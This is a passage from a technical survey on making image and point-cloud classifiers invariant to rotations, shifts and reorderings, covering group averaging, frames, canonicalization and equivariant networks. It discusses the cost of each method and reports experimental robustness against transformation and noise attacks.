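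$$|e(h)| \le \sqrt{|G|}\; E.$$

An error concentrated on one starting point comes close to this limit. For 20 items, $\sqrt{|G|}$ is about 1.6 billion, so the typical error can be tiny even when the error at some ordering is large, though the attacker has to find that ordering.

For example, suppose a base model has a margin of +1 on 95% of the orderings of a list and −1 on the other 5%, which are scattered randomly. Averaging over all orderings gives a margin of +0.9. If the defender instead uses a fixed sample of eight orderings, the attacker needs a starting order that puts at least five of the eight copies in the bad 5%. About one starting order in 65,000 does. An attacker with the weights and the sample can find one offline in moments, and the system will misclassify it every time.

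The attacker loses much of this advantage if the defender draws $m$ new random transformations for every query. A uniformly random reordering of a list is equally likely to produce any ordering in the list's orbit, so the attack has the same chance of success whichever ordering the attacker submits. The attacker can only keep trying and hope for a draw that is unlucky for the defender.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of one. It bounds how far the mean of independent, bounded random numbers can stray from its expected value. Let the scores lie between 0 and 1, and let $\gamma > 0$ be the margin of the full average on $x$. The gap between the correct class and any one wrong class then lies between −1 and 1 on each copy, and the probability that its sample mean falls to zero or below is at most $e^{-m\gamma^2/2}$. With $C$ classes and $T$ tries, adding up the probabilities of all the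 possible failures gives

$$P(\text{the attacker ever succeeds}) \le T\,(C-1)\,e^{-m\gamma^2/2}.$$

To keep this below $\delta$, the defender needs $m \ge \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{T(C-1)}{\delta}$ copies, a number that does not depend on the size of the group. With two classes, a million tries and $\delta = 0.01$, a margin of 0.9 requires 46 copies and a margin of 0.2 requires 922. The bound does not cover inputs that the full average misclassifies.

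Eight copies are too few even with fresh draws, because in the example above each try would still have about a 1 in 65,000 chance of succeeding. But the attacker would have to make those tries against the live system, and a list that worked once would almost certainly fail the next time. If the attacker can predict the draws, perhaps because the software computes them from the input, they can search offline again.

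A large enough fixed sample can also be safe. For one given list, the attacker has at most $|G|$ starting points, so $|G|$ replaces $T$ in the formula. With two classes, 20 items and $\delta = 0.01$, a margin of 0.9 then requires 116 copies and a margin of 0.2 requires 2,348. This guarantee holds only for lists chosen independently of the sample, because an attacker who knows the sample can search many lists for one on which it fails.

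Tahmasebi and Weber discuss how many transformed copies a fixed sample needs for its average to be close to the full group average. For one smooth function, a fixed sample can be accurate on all inputs, but the number of copies needed grows with the dimension and volume of the input space. A sample that is accurate for all functions of a given smoothness can require on the order of $|G|$ copies, even at a single input.

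### Reynolds designs

The lower bound of $|G|$ copies assumes a rich class of functions, weights that don't depend on the input, and a model that one can only query. Exact methods that evaluate fewer copies drop at least one of these assumptions.

Sannai and colleagues need fewer copies because they restrict which functions they average. They define a *Reynolds design* for a function as a subset of the group over which the function's average equals its average over the whole group. If a function depends only on the first item of a list of $n$, the $n$ cyclic shifts are a design, because each item comes first exactly once. A 20-item list then needs only 20 copies. If the function depends on the first two items, a design needs one ordering for each ordered pair, which is $n(n-1)$ orderings, or 380 for 20 items. Sannai and colleagues prove that, with a suitable choice of functions to average,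 designs of this size are enough to build every continuous equivariant map from graphs on $n$ nodes to graphs on the same nodes.

A design for one function can fail for another. For example, averaging $f = x_1x_2$ over the four cyclic shifts of a list of four numbers gives ¼ for (1, 1, 0, 0) but 0 for its reordering (1, 0, 1, 0). A defender who averaged a general network over only the cyclic shifts would lose the guarantee of invariance to reordering.

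### Frames and canonicalization

Another shortcut lets the choice of copies depend on the input. Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, define a *frame* as a rule that assigns to each input $x$ a set $F(x)$ of group members, such that $F(hx) = hF(x)$ for every $h$. The averaged score is

$$\frac{1}{|F(x)|}\sum_{g \in F(x)} f(g^{-1}x).$$

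Averaging over the frame is exactly invariant. If the attacker submits $hx$ instead of $x$, every $g$ in the frame becomes $hg$. Since $(hg)^{-1}hx = g^{-1}x$, the model receives the same copies as it would for $x$.

Their main example is a cloud of points in three-dimensional space, which an attacker may rotate, reflect or shift. The method moves the centre of the cloud to the origin and finds its principal axes, the three perpendicular directions along which the points spread most, least and by an intermediate amount. It then turns the cloud so that these directions become the coordinate axes. Each axis can point either way, so the frame has $2^3 = 8$ members. The method therefore needs only eight evaluations instead of an average over infinitely many rotations. It also handles shifts, which cannot be averaged over uniformly. The frame is undefined when the cloud spreads equally in two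 of the directions, as the points on a perfectly round vase would.

Canonicalization evaluates only one copy. It moves each input to a chosen representative of its orbit, for instance by sorting a list, and runs the model on that. Reordering the list doesn't change the output, because the sorted version is the same. This gives the same guarantee against group attacks as a full average, with far less computation. However, canonicalization is vulnerable when the attacker can also change the input slightly.

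If two lists of plain numbers are close, they stay close after sorting. For example, (5, 3, 3) and (5, 3.01, 3) become (3, 3, 5) and (3, 3.01, 5). *Recent developments in geometric machine learning* (Jegelka and Tahmasebi, 2025) shows that this may not hold when each item is a pair of numbers. Sorting the list (5, 1), (3, 7), (3, 8) by first number, with ties broken by the second, gives (3, 7), (3, 8), (5, 1). If the 3 in (3, 7) changes to 3.01, the sorted list becomes (3, 8), (3.01, 7), (5, 1). The change of 0.01 swaps the first two items, so the model receives 8 where it previously received 7.

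Aligning a point cloud to its principal axes has the same problem. If the cloud spreads almost equally in two directions, moving a few points slightly can change which direction is longer, and the aligned cloud then turns by 90 degrees.

An attacker can use this to change which rotated copy the model scores. The photograph from the previous section had margins of +2.0, +0.6, −0.5 and +0.3 at the four angles, and a canonicalized model uses only one of them. If its rule for choosing a view is close to a tie between upright and upside-down, a little noise can take the margin from +2.0 to −0.5. The averaged model's margin stays near +0.6. If a change of size $\delta$ can alter the base model's score by at most $L\delta$, the same limit holds for each rotated copy and so for their mean.

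### Why a better rule doesn't always help

For some groups, no choice of representative avoids the jumps. Two points in a plane show why. Suppose a rule decides which point comes first, whatever order they arrive in, and its choice never jumps. Suppose also that the points are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the rule puts (1, 0) first. If the pair turns slowly through 180 degrees about the origin, the points never meet, so the rule must keep the same point first throughout. That point ends at (−1, 0). But the pair now occupies the same two positions as at the start, where the rule put (1, 0) first, so the rule must have jumped somewhere.

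Dym and colleagues use topology to prove that no continuous canonicalization exists for reordering two or more points in two or more dimensions, or for rotating a cloud with at least as many points as dimensions. Reordering points on a line is an exception because two points there cannot change places without meeting.

For reorderings of points in two or more dimensions, a larger frame keeps every continuous model continuous only if it contains all $n!$ orderings, which makes it the Reynolds operator. A frame that preserves continuity must assign the same set of orderings to nearby inputs, as long as no two points in the input coincide. We can move continuously from any such input to any other without two points colliding, so the set is the same for all of them. But the definition of a frame requires $F(hx) = hF(x)$, and the only non-empty set that stays the same under every $h$ is the whole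 group. For rotations in the plane, Dym and colleagues show that no frame of bounded size preserves continuity.

Giving the copies unequal weights that change with the input does work. For $n$ distinct points in $d$ dimensions, Dym and colleagues fix $n(d-1)$ directions and sort the points along each of them. They weight each ordering in proportion to the smallest gap between two points in that direction. This gap shrinks to zero as two points change places, so the ordering has no influence when it flips. For 100 points in the plane, this reduces the number of copies from 100! to 100. If points may coincide, the construction needs on the order of $n^{2(d-1)}$ copies.

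On the handwritten digits, sorting by horizontal position gave 85.6% accuracy, and the two versions of the weighted method gave 88.4% and 88.7%. To save time, Dym and colleagues drew 25 random orderings from the weighted frames at test time, so the weighted method was not exactly invariant in these tests. With a single draw, both versions fell to about 75%, well below sorting.

*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (Lin and Levie, 2025) removes the jumps in another way. Its method searches for the transformation that gives each class its highest score, and uses that score. A maximum over transformed copies is invariant, and under the paper's conditions it is continuous. However, finding the exact maximum over a finite group generally takes $|G|$ evaluations, the same as the average. A search that stops early may end at a different transformed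 copy when the attacker changes the starting point.

### Averaging against canonicalization in practice

Continuity also affects accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *When and How to Canonize*, Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026) compare the methods by *covering number*, the number of small balls needed to cover all the inputs a model may receive. Their upper bound on the gap between training and test error grows with this number. They prove that the covering number for a canonicalized model lies between those for an averaged model and an unprotected one. These two differ by a factor of at most $|G|$, so the choice of method should matter less for a small group. They note that the bounds may be loose.

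In the experiments, accuracy followed the predicted order. They compared four networks on rotated handwritten digits, using the group of quarter-turns. The ordinary network classified 94.7% of the digits correctly. Canonicalization, with a second network choosing the orientation, reached 95.5% when that second network had random weights and 96.5% when it was trained. Averaging over the four turns reached 97.3%.

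They also classified three-dimensional shapes from 40 categories, first aligning each shape with its principal axes. Averaging over the eight possible directions of the axes gave 76.0% accuracy. A fixed rule for choosing the directions gave 74.2%, and ignoring the ambiguity in direction gave 72.9%. All three accuracies were measured without an attack.

A good canonicalization can come close to the accuracy of a model that is invariant by design. On these shapes, where the order of the points should not matter, a plain network got 44.1% right. Sorting the points by their first coordinate, with the others breaking ties, raised this to 69.2%. Sorting them along a Hilbert curve, a space-filling path that keeps its neighbouring points close together, raised it to 74.2%. A network with built-in invariance got 75.5%. The full average was infeasible because it would have required evaluating every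 ordering of the points.

### Building the symmetry into the model

The remaining shortcuts cannot treat the model as a black box. One is to build the network from equivariant layers. For reorderings of a list, a layer that multiplies the list by a matrix of weights is equivariant only if all the diagonal weights are equal and all the off-diagonal weights are equal. Jegelka and Tahmasebi write the output for item $i$ as $\alpha_1 x_i + \alpha_2 \sum_j x_j$, up to a choice of constants. A list of 20 numbers then needs two weights instead of 400. Summing the last layer's outputs makes the whole network invariant, so a single pass is enough. However, this method requires designing and training a new network. Jegelka and Tahmasebi also note that it does not suit every symmetry, and that some equivariant networks cannot represent every invariant function.

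*Spectral averaging* applies to models that are weighted sums of fixed functions. *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for kernel regression. The polynomial from the first section shows how it works. The coefficients of $x^2 + 3y$ on $x$, $y$, $x^2$ and $y^2$ are (0, 3, 1, 0). A polynomial in these terms is invariant under swapping $x$ and $y$ if its first two coefficients are equal and its last two are equal. The nearest list of coefficients that meets these conditions is (1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is the group average. This calculation doesn't evaluate any transformed copies, because $R$ is an orthogonal projection and can be computed from the conditions that define the subspace it projects onto.

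Each member of the group gives one set of linear conditions on the coefficients. A function that is invariant under $g$ and $h$ is also invariant under $gh$, so it is enough to impose the conditions for a set of members that generates the group. A generating set needs at most $\log_2|G|$ members, because adding a member not yet generated at least doubles the number of transformations generated. For all permutations of 20 items that limit is 61, but two are enough, one that swaps the first two items and one that moves every item along by one place, with the last moving to the front.

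Soleymani and colleagues prove that their method runs in time polynomial in $\log|G|$. Its error shrinks with more data at the same rate as that of ordinary kernel regression. A follow-up, *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to infinite groups. A model with $r$ coefficients needs at most $r$ informative transformations, and on the order of $r^2$ random draws are enough to find them with high probability.

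Spectral averaging avoids the lower bound of $|G|$ copies because it changes the model's coefficients directly. The bound applies to methods that can only query a model on transformed inputs and combine the answers with fixed weights. On a black box, the same approach again requires many evaluations. For sign changes of 20 numbers, one can average over the first sign, then average the result over the second, and so on. Each step averages only two terms but doubles the number of evaluations, so 20 steps take $2^{20}$. A trained deep network has no short list of coefficients on which the transformations act linearly, so spectral averaging cannot make it invariant after training.

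| Method | Model runs per input | Exact invariance | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full group average | $\lvert G\rvert$ | Yes | Kept |
| Fixed random sample | Chosen by the defender | No | Kept |
| Fresh random sample | Chosen by the defender | No, but the chance of failure has a bound | Output varies from query to query |
| Reynolds design | Size of the design, e.g. $n(n-1)$ | Only for matching functions | Kept |
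| Frame | Size of the frame, e.g. 8 | Yes, where the frame is defined | Often lost |
| Weighted frame | e.g. $n(d-1)$ for distinct points | Yes, if one uses every copy | Kept |
| Canonicalization | 1 | Yes | Lost for many groups |
| Equivariant layers | 1, in a purpose-built network | Yes | Kept |
| Spectral averaging | 1, in a model with linear coefficients | Yes | Kept |

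## Does it stop rotation and translation attacks on real images and 3D shapes?

An invariant classifier completely stops attacks that rearrange an image's pixels without changing their values, such as quarter-turns and whole-pixel shifts that wrap around the edge. It also stops rotations of 3D shapes stored as lists of points. It only partly stops small rotations and camera-like shifts of photographs, because these change the pixel values and push part of the picture out of the frame. The best results against these attacks come from combining invariance with training on transformed images.

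Most of the experiments use canonicalization or built-in invariance instead of the full Reynolds average, but they test the same guarantee.

### Small turns and shifts against ordinary classifiers

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by up to about 10% of its width and height. They tested this on three standard data sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). The strongest attack tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and succeeded if any of them fooled the network. The table gives the percentage of images that ordinary networks classified correctly.

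| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random transformation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Search by following the gradient | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of all 775 | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

Gradient search, the standard way to find harmful pixel noise, works badly for rotations and translations. The network's loss has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, and the search gets stuck on them. Testing a CIFAR-10 network only with gradients would overestimate its robust accuracy by 60 percentage points.

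For most images on which the attack succeeded, only a few transformations caused errors, which suggests taking a vote across random transformations. Engstrom and colleagues made several copies of each submitted image, randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and chose the most common label. On ImageNet this raised an ordinary network's accuracy under the full attack from 31.4% to 40.2%. On MNIST it lowered accuracy under attack from 26.0% to 18.8%. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy under attack by five points but lowered accuracy on unmodified images by twelve.

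Voting worked better when the network could classify the transformed copies well. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations of each training image and trained some networks on the one with the highest loss. For a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, voting raised accuracy under attack from 71.2% to 81.5%. The vote is still not a group average, because if the attacker turns the image by 30 degrees, some of the copies will be at 45 degrees, beyond the attacker's limit.

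### Training a network to ignore the transformations

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, used nearly the same attack and added a penalty to the training. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they chose the most damaging of ten random transformations, $x'$, and minimised

$$\ell(f(x'), y) + \lambda\, D(f(x'), f(x)).$$

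Here $\ell$ is the usual loss, $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 9.5% with ordinary training, 58.3% with random rotations and shifts in training, 71.2% with the worst of ten, and 77.5% with the worst of ten plus the penalty. On photographs of house numbers (SVHN), the corresponding accuracies were 18.9%, 82.6%, 90.4% and 92.7%.

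They also proved that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy if every transformed version of an image has the same label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, a classifier that minimises the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss. Consistent with this, clean accuracy on house numbers rose from 95.5% to 96.1%, but on CIFAR-10 it fell from 92.1% to 90.4%. House numbers already appear at various tilts, so training on tilted copies matches the test data better.

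The same experiments included G-ResNet44, a network with built-in equivariance to quarter-turns, reflections and shifts. It classified 93.4% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 16.9% under attack, little better than the ordinary network's 9.5%. Adding random rotations to its training raised its accuracy under attack to 71.6%.

The low figure is consistent with the guarantee. Invariance to quarter-turns means that an image turned by 10 degrees gets the same scores as one turned by 100 degrees, but its scores can still differ from those of the unturned image. The attacker's angles run from −30 to +30 degrees, so no two of them differ by 90, and the guarantee doesn't require the scores to match at any two of them.

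### Why a 30-degree turn is not a group action on pixels

The guarantee does not extend to a larger group of twelve 30-degree turns, because it holds only if two turns in a row give exactly the same pixels as the single combined turn. Quarter-turns satisfy this because they move each pixel onto the position of another. A 30-degree turn moves most pixels to places between positions, so software has to interpolate, filling each new pixel with a mixture of the nearest old ones.

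For example, a 5 by 5 pixel image has positions numbered from −2 to 2 in each direction, with (0, 0) at the centre. The image is black except for one white pixel, with brightness 1, at (2, 0).

1. Turn the image by +30 degrees. The white pixel should land at about (1.73, 1), where there is no pixel. Bilinear interpolation, which mixes the four nearest pixels, gives brightness 0.67 to (2, 1), 0.23 to (1, 1) and 0.07 to (2, 2).
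2. Turn the result by −30 degrees. The pixel at (2, 0) takes its value from the point (1.73, 1), which lies between (1, 1) and (2, 1). Its new brightness is 0.27 × 0.23 + 0.73 × 0.67 = 0.55.

The white pixel comes back at about half its brightness, and four pixels that were black now have brightness between 0.05 and 0.10. If the white pixel starts in the corner, at (2, 2), the first turn moves it outside the grid and leaves a brightness of 0.20 on one pixel, and the second turn restores the corner to only 0.04. In a large square photograph, a 30-degree turn pushes about 15% of the picture out of the frame.

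Blurring and lost corners break the guarantee for an average over twelve angles. For the original image, the copy at 0 degrees is sharp. If the attacker submits the image turned by 30 degrees, the defender has to turn it back to get the matching copy, and the two turns blur it and cut off its corners. The two sums no longer contain the same terms, so the scores can differ. The guarantee holds only for quarter-turns, so the submitted image gets the same scores at 30, 120, 210 and 300 degrees.

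Shifts can fail in the same way. Moving a photograph three pixels to the right pushes three columns out of the frame, and moving it back leaves a black stripe in their place. A cyclic shift avoids this by bringing the lost columns in at the other side, so whole-pixel cyclic shifts form a group. Half-pixel shifts need interpolation again. With bilinear mixing, the row 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 when it moves half a pixel to the right, and 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 when it moves back.

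Most of the accuracy that ordinary networks lose under attack is not due to parts of the image leaving the frame. Engstrom and colleagues repeated their attack on images with a wide black border, so that nothing left the frame. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained on such images still fell to 6.6%, and that of an ImageNet network fell to 15.4%.

The pixels that fill the empty space matter more. One of their CIFAR-10 networks, trained on rotated images with black corners, kept 59.9% accuracy when the attack also left black corners. Accuracy fell to 40.6% when the attack filled the corners with a mirror image of the photograph instead. An attacker who can choose the filling can make changes that no rotation group includes.

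### Turning photographs through the full circle

In *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues tested invariant classifiers against every whole-degree rotation of images from CIFAR-10, HAM10000 (skin lesions) and CUB-200 (birds).

One of their defences gives the network four copies of the image, rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and pools the internal features before the last layer. If the pooling is a mean and the last layer is linear, this is the same as averaging the raw scores over the four rotations.

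Another defence is a canonicalization called orbit mapping. It draws arrows in the direction in which the image gets brighter, averages them over two circles around the centre, and turns the image until the average arrow points upwards. If the attacker turns the photograph by 40 degrees, the average arrow also turns by 40 degrees, so the correction cancels the attack. The cancellation is exact for an ideal image without pixels. On real images, interpolation disturbs the average arrow, and if that arrow is very short, a small disturbance can change its direction a lot.

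The table gives accuracy on unmodified images, followed by accuracy under the worst rotation.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.0 / 1.3 | 93.8 / 82.5 | 77.4 / 8.1 |
| Random rotations in training | 85.5 / 44.7 | 93.3 / 82.3 | 69.9 / 41.0 |
| Training on the worst of 10 rotations | 69.3 / 50.2 | 92.3 / 85.0 | 64.5 / 42.8 |
| Pooling four quarter-turns | 93.6 / 20.2 | 93.2 / 88.2 | 76.8 / 59.0 |
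| Pooling, with random rotations in training | 91.4 / 67.3 | 93.4 / 88.1 | 73.5 / 62.8 |
| Orbit mapping | 88.0 / 68.6 | 93.3 / 88.0 | 71.2 / 58.8 |
| Pooling and orbit mapping | 91.9 / 76.3 | 93.8 / 89.8 | 76.8 / 69.2 |
| All three | 90.5 / 80.1 | 93.7 / 89.3 | 74.8 / 67.8 |

Pooling gives angles a quarter-turn apart the same scores, so only 90 of the attacker's 360 angles can give different results. It lowers clean accuracy by less than one point on each of the three datasets. Under attack, it does better than both kinds of training on the skin lesions and birds. On CIFAR-10, training does clearly better, perhaps because the images are small. Gandikota and colleagues suspect that interpolation does the most harm at low resolution. They also trained their CIFAR-10 network from scratch, while the other two were pretrained on ImageNet.

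Accuracy under attack depends heavily on the attacker's choice of interpolation. With pooling on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst rotation was 27.9% with bicubic interpolation, which is smooth, but only 3.1% with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies the closest pixel and makes edges jagged. Training on the worst of ten rotations has the same weakness. The network in the table was trained only on bilinear rotations, and its accuracy fell from 50.2% to 37.0% when the attacker used nearest-neighbour interpolation.

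Adding orbit mapping to a network already trained on rotated images raised its worst-case accuracy from 44.7% to 52.2%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 85.5% to 79.3%. The network had probably never seen images rotated twice. Retraining it with the mapping recovered the clean accuracy and raised worst-case accuracy to 71.1%.

Building more rotations into a network narrows the gap between its scores on the standard test and under the worst rotation, but doesn't close it. On rotated handwritten digits, a network with four built-in rotations scored 98.7% on the standard test and 96.8% under the worst rotation. A version with sixteen scored 99.2% and 98.2%.

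These tests may be harsher than some real attacks because the software rotates an image that a camera has already divided into pixels. Gandikota and colleagues expect fewer artefacts when an attacker turns the object in front of the camera, because the image is then divided into pixels only once.

### Shifting photographs

Cyclic shifts test the proof well because one can compare an attack that stays exactly within the group with one that nearly does. A Reynolds average over all whole-pixel shifts of a 224×224 image would need 50,176 evaluations, so researchers build the invariance into the network instead.

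Ordinary image networks lose shift invariance when they reduce the resolution by keeping every second pixel. In a row of pixels 5, 1, 4, 2, 6, 0, this keeps 5, 4, 6. If the row shifts by one place to 0, 5, 1, 4, 2, 6, the same rule keeps 0, 1, 2, and the rest of the network receives different numbers. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, instead compare the two sets of alternate pixels and keep the one with the larger norm, which is 5, 4, 6 for both rows. This method, adaptive polyphase sampling, is a canonicalization inside the network.

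*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) tested adaptive sampling in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The attacker could apply any of 169 cyclic shifts to each ImageNet image, moving it up to six pixels in each direction. The attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 82.0% to 70.9%, while the network with adaptive sampling scored 81.3% both with and without the attack, consistent with the proof.

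When the attack used shifts in half-pixel steps, the adaptive network's accuracy fell to 78.2%. The network blocked most of this attack because it gives the same answer for any two shifts that differ by whole pixels. The 169 possible shifts therefore amount to only four: no shift, or half a pixel horizontally, vertically or both. Michaeli and Soudry expect other fractions to do more damage.

Their own design removes detail that is too fine for the next resolution before it discards any pixels. Its accuracy was 81.8% without an attack, 81.3% under whole-pixel shifts and 81.1% under half-pixel shifts. Achieving this nearly exact invariance to fractional shifts took 487 hours of training, compared with 69 for the ordinary network and 98 for adaptive sampling.

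Michaeli and Soudry also tested crop-shifts, which move a cropping window over a larger photograph, and bilinear shifts by sixths of a pixel, because a real camera movement doesn't wrap the right edge of the scene round to the left. Their network was more accurate than the other transformers under both attacks, although neither attack belongs to the group the network was built for.

Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, isolated the effect of exact invariance in a smaller version of this network. They added a positional encoding, which marks where each patch lies in the image and so breaks shift invariance. One version kept the encoding permanently, while another faded it out during training and became invariant again.

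| Version | Unmodified images | Random cyclic shifts |
|---|---|---|
| No positional encoding | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| Positional encoding kept | 71.4 | 70.3 |
| Positional encoding faded out | 71.1 | 71.1 |

When the attacker searched for the worst cyclic shift, the version that kept the signal lost much more accuracy than the two invariant ones. The three versions behaved much more alike under crop-shifts and bilinear shifts, so exact cyclic invariance gave little extra protection against the shifts a camera would produce. Much of the advantage over other transformers in the crop-shift test may come from other parts of the design, such as the removal of fine detail.

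### Rotating 3D shapes

A point cloud stores the coordinates of each point, and rotating it multiplies them by a matrix. This needs no pixel grid, loses no corners and can be undone apart from rounding error, so the proof holds in practice.

Gandikota and colleagues tested PointNet, a standard network for point clouds, on shapes from 40 categories. Without a defence, it classified 85.3% of the unmodified shapes correctly. Its accuracy fell to 10.6% on average over 256 rotations, and to 0.3% when the attacker chose the worst rotation for each shape. Training on random rotations raised worst-case accuracy to 45.5% but lowered accuracy on unmodified shapes to 63.9%.

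Centring each shape and aligning it to its principal axes gave 75.4% accuracy on the unmodified shapes, on average over the rotations, and under the worst rotation. Accuracy was also 75.4% under shifts of up to ten units, which had reduced the unprotected network's accuracy to zero. Dividing the coordinates by the average distance from the origin gave 85.3% accuracy at every scale from a thousandth to a thousand times the original size.

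To align a shape, Gandikota and colleagues use the first point in its list to decide which way each axis points. PointNet's output doesn't depend on the order of the points, but this alignment does, so an attacker who can reorder the list as well as rotate the shape might flip an axis. Averaging over the eight possible combinations of axis directions, as in the frame method, would remove the dependence on order as long as the axes themselves are well defined.

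Alignment lowers clean accuracy by ten points, probably because it discards orientation, which is useful information in this data set, where the shapes are consistently oriented. Michaeli and colleagues report a similar trade-off for Rapidash, another point-cloud network. A version that could use the orientation scored 88.0% on the original shapes but 14.8% after random rotations. The equivariant version scored 83.7% and 83.6%.

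They also attacked a rotation-equivariant form of PointNet by drawing more and more random rotations and keeping the worst one. They tested the same trained network with and without its positional encoding. Removing the encoding made the network consistently more accurate under attack, though keeping it could be slightly better on ordinary tests.

### Averaging compared with training on transformed data

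Training on transformed data works for many changes that no group average could cover, such as blur and fog, which have no inverse because they destroy information. In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang attacked ImageNet networks with 24 kinds of change, including rotation, blur, noise, snow and fog, trying 50 random versions of each. Training with a randomly chosen kind of change applied to each image raised the mean accuracy under attack from 21.4% to 50.0%, without lowering accuracy on unmodified images.

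It is less clear how much computation the training needs. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, Sehwag and colleagues found that training with one random transformation per image worked about as well as training with the worst of ten, and took a sixth of the computation. On the full data set, however, Engstrom and colleagues found that random transformations gave 32.9% accuracy under rotation and shift attacks, while the worst of ten gave 52.8%. Random transformations also lowered clean accuracy by ten points, while the worst of ten left it unchanged. One random transformation per image may therefore not be enough for harder tasks.

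Training gives no certificate, so confidence in its robustness depends on how thoroughly attacks were searched for. This is a modest weakness for rotations and shifts, because the search covers only three numbers. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of combinations tested from 775 to 7,500, accuracy fell only slightly. A change in the attack's details, such as the interpolation or the way the border is filled, is a larger risk.

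Averaging over quarter-turns quadruples the computation for prediction, while training on the worst of ten transformations multiplies the computation for training by five or six. Pooling over quarter-turns and training on rotated images work well together because they cover different angles. With pooling, the network only has to learn to handle the angles between one quarter-turn and the next. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst rotation was 20.2% with pooling alone, 44.7% with random rotations in training alone, and 67.3% with both.

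## Does it protect against small changes that lie outside the group?

Averaging alone does not protect against small changes outside the group. It never makes the scores more sensitive to noise, but it can shrink the margin that the noise has to overcome, and robustness depends on both. In experiments, networks with built-in symmetry have sometimes been more robust to noise than ordinary ones and sometimes less. An attacker who knows about the averaging can also design noise that harms all the transformed copies at once.

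### What averaging does to the gradient

The gradient of a score, written $\nabla f(x)$, lists how fast the score changes as each pixel changes. It points in the direction that raises the score fastest, so most noise attacks follow it. If each member $g$ acts as a matrix, as it does when it moves pixels around, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla Rf(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{\top}\, \nabla f(gx).$$

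For a turn by 90 degrees, the transpose $g^{\top}$ reverses the turn. The averaged model's gradient is therefore the mean of the base model's gradients on the four copies, with each gradient turned back to match the original photograph.

The mean of several gradients is shorter than their average length unless they all point the same way, in which case the two are equal. If the four gradients are perpendicular to each other and equally long, their mean is half as long as each of them. With $|G|$ such gradients, the mean is shorter by a factor of $\sqrt{|G|}$.

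The same reasoning applies to changes that are not tiny. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest $L$ for which $|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\|$ always holds, where $\|x-y\|$ is the distance between the inputs. If the group preserves distances, as moving pixels around does, then

$$|Rf(x) - Rf(y)| \le \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} |f(gx) - f(gy)| \le \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} L\,\|gx - gy\| = L\,\|x - y\|.$$

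Averaging therefore cannot raise the Lipschitz constant, but it also changes the margin. If the margin is $m$ and changes by at most $L$ per unit of noise, the prediction is guaranteed safe only from noise shorter than $m/L$. Suppose the photograph has margins of +2.0, +0.6, −0.5 and +0.3 at the four angles, and $L = 4$. The base model is safe on the upright photograph up to a distance of 0.5. The averaged model's margin is 0.6, so its safe distance is only 0.15 unless averaging also lowers the constant. The constant would have to fall below 1.2 for the averaged model to have the larger safe distance.

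Averaging preserves any robustness that the base model has on the whole orbit. Suppose the base model labels every copy $gx$ correctly under all noise up to length $r$. If an attacker adds such noise $\delta$ to $x$, the copies become $gx + g\delta$, and $g\delta$ is as long as $\delta$. The correct class then has the highest score on every copy, so it also has the highest mean score. The averaged model can be less robust than the base model on upright photographs, but it is at least as robust as the base model at its worst angle.

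### Linear classifiers keep only what the group leaves fixed

The distance to the nearest adversarial example is easy to calculate for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. With weights $w$, noise needs a length of $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|$ to reach the boundary between the classes. Averaging replaces $w$ by

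$$\bar w = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} g^{\top} w,$$

which is the part of $w$ that no member of the group changes.

For example, suppose the input is two numbers, the group swaps them, and the base model has weights (3, 1). The averaged weights are then (2, 2).

| Input | Distance to the boundary, base model | Distance to the boundary, averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | 0.32 | 0.71 |
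| (1, 1) | 1.26 | 1.41 |

Averaging makes the first input easier to attack and the other two harder. If only inputs like (1, 0) occur in practice, averaging reduces robustness to noise.

The loss can be much larger when the group leaves little fixed. Averaging over quarter-turns of a 28×28 image gives the same weight to each set of four pixels that the turns map onto one another, which reduces the free weights from 784 to 196. Cyclic shifts can move any pixel to any other position, so averaging over them makes all the weights equal, and the classifier can only use the total brightness.

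### A white dot and a black dot

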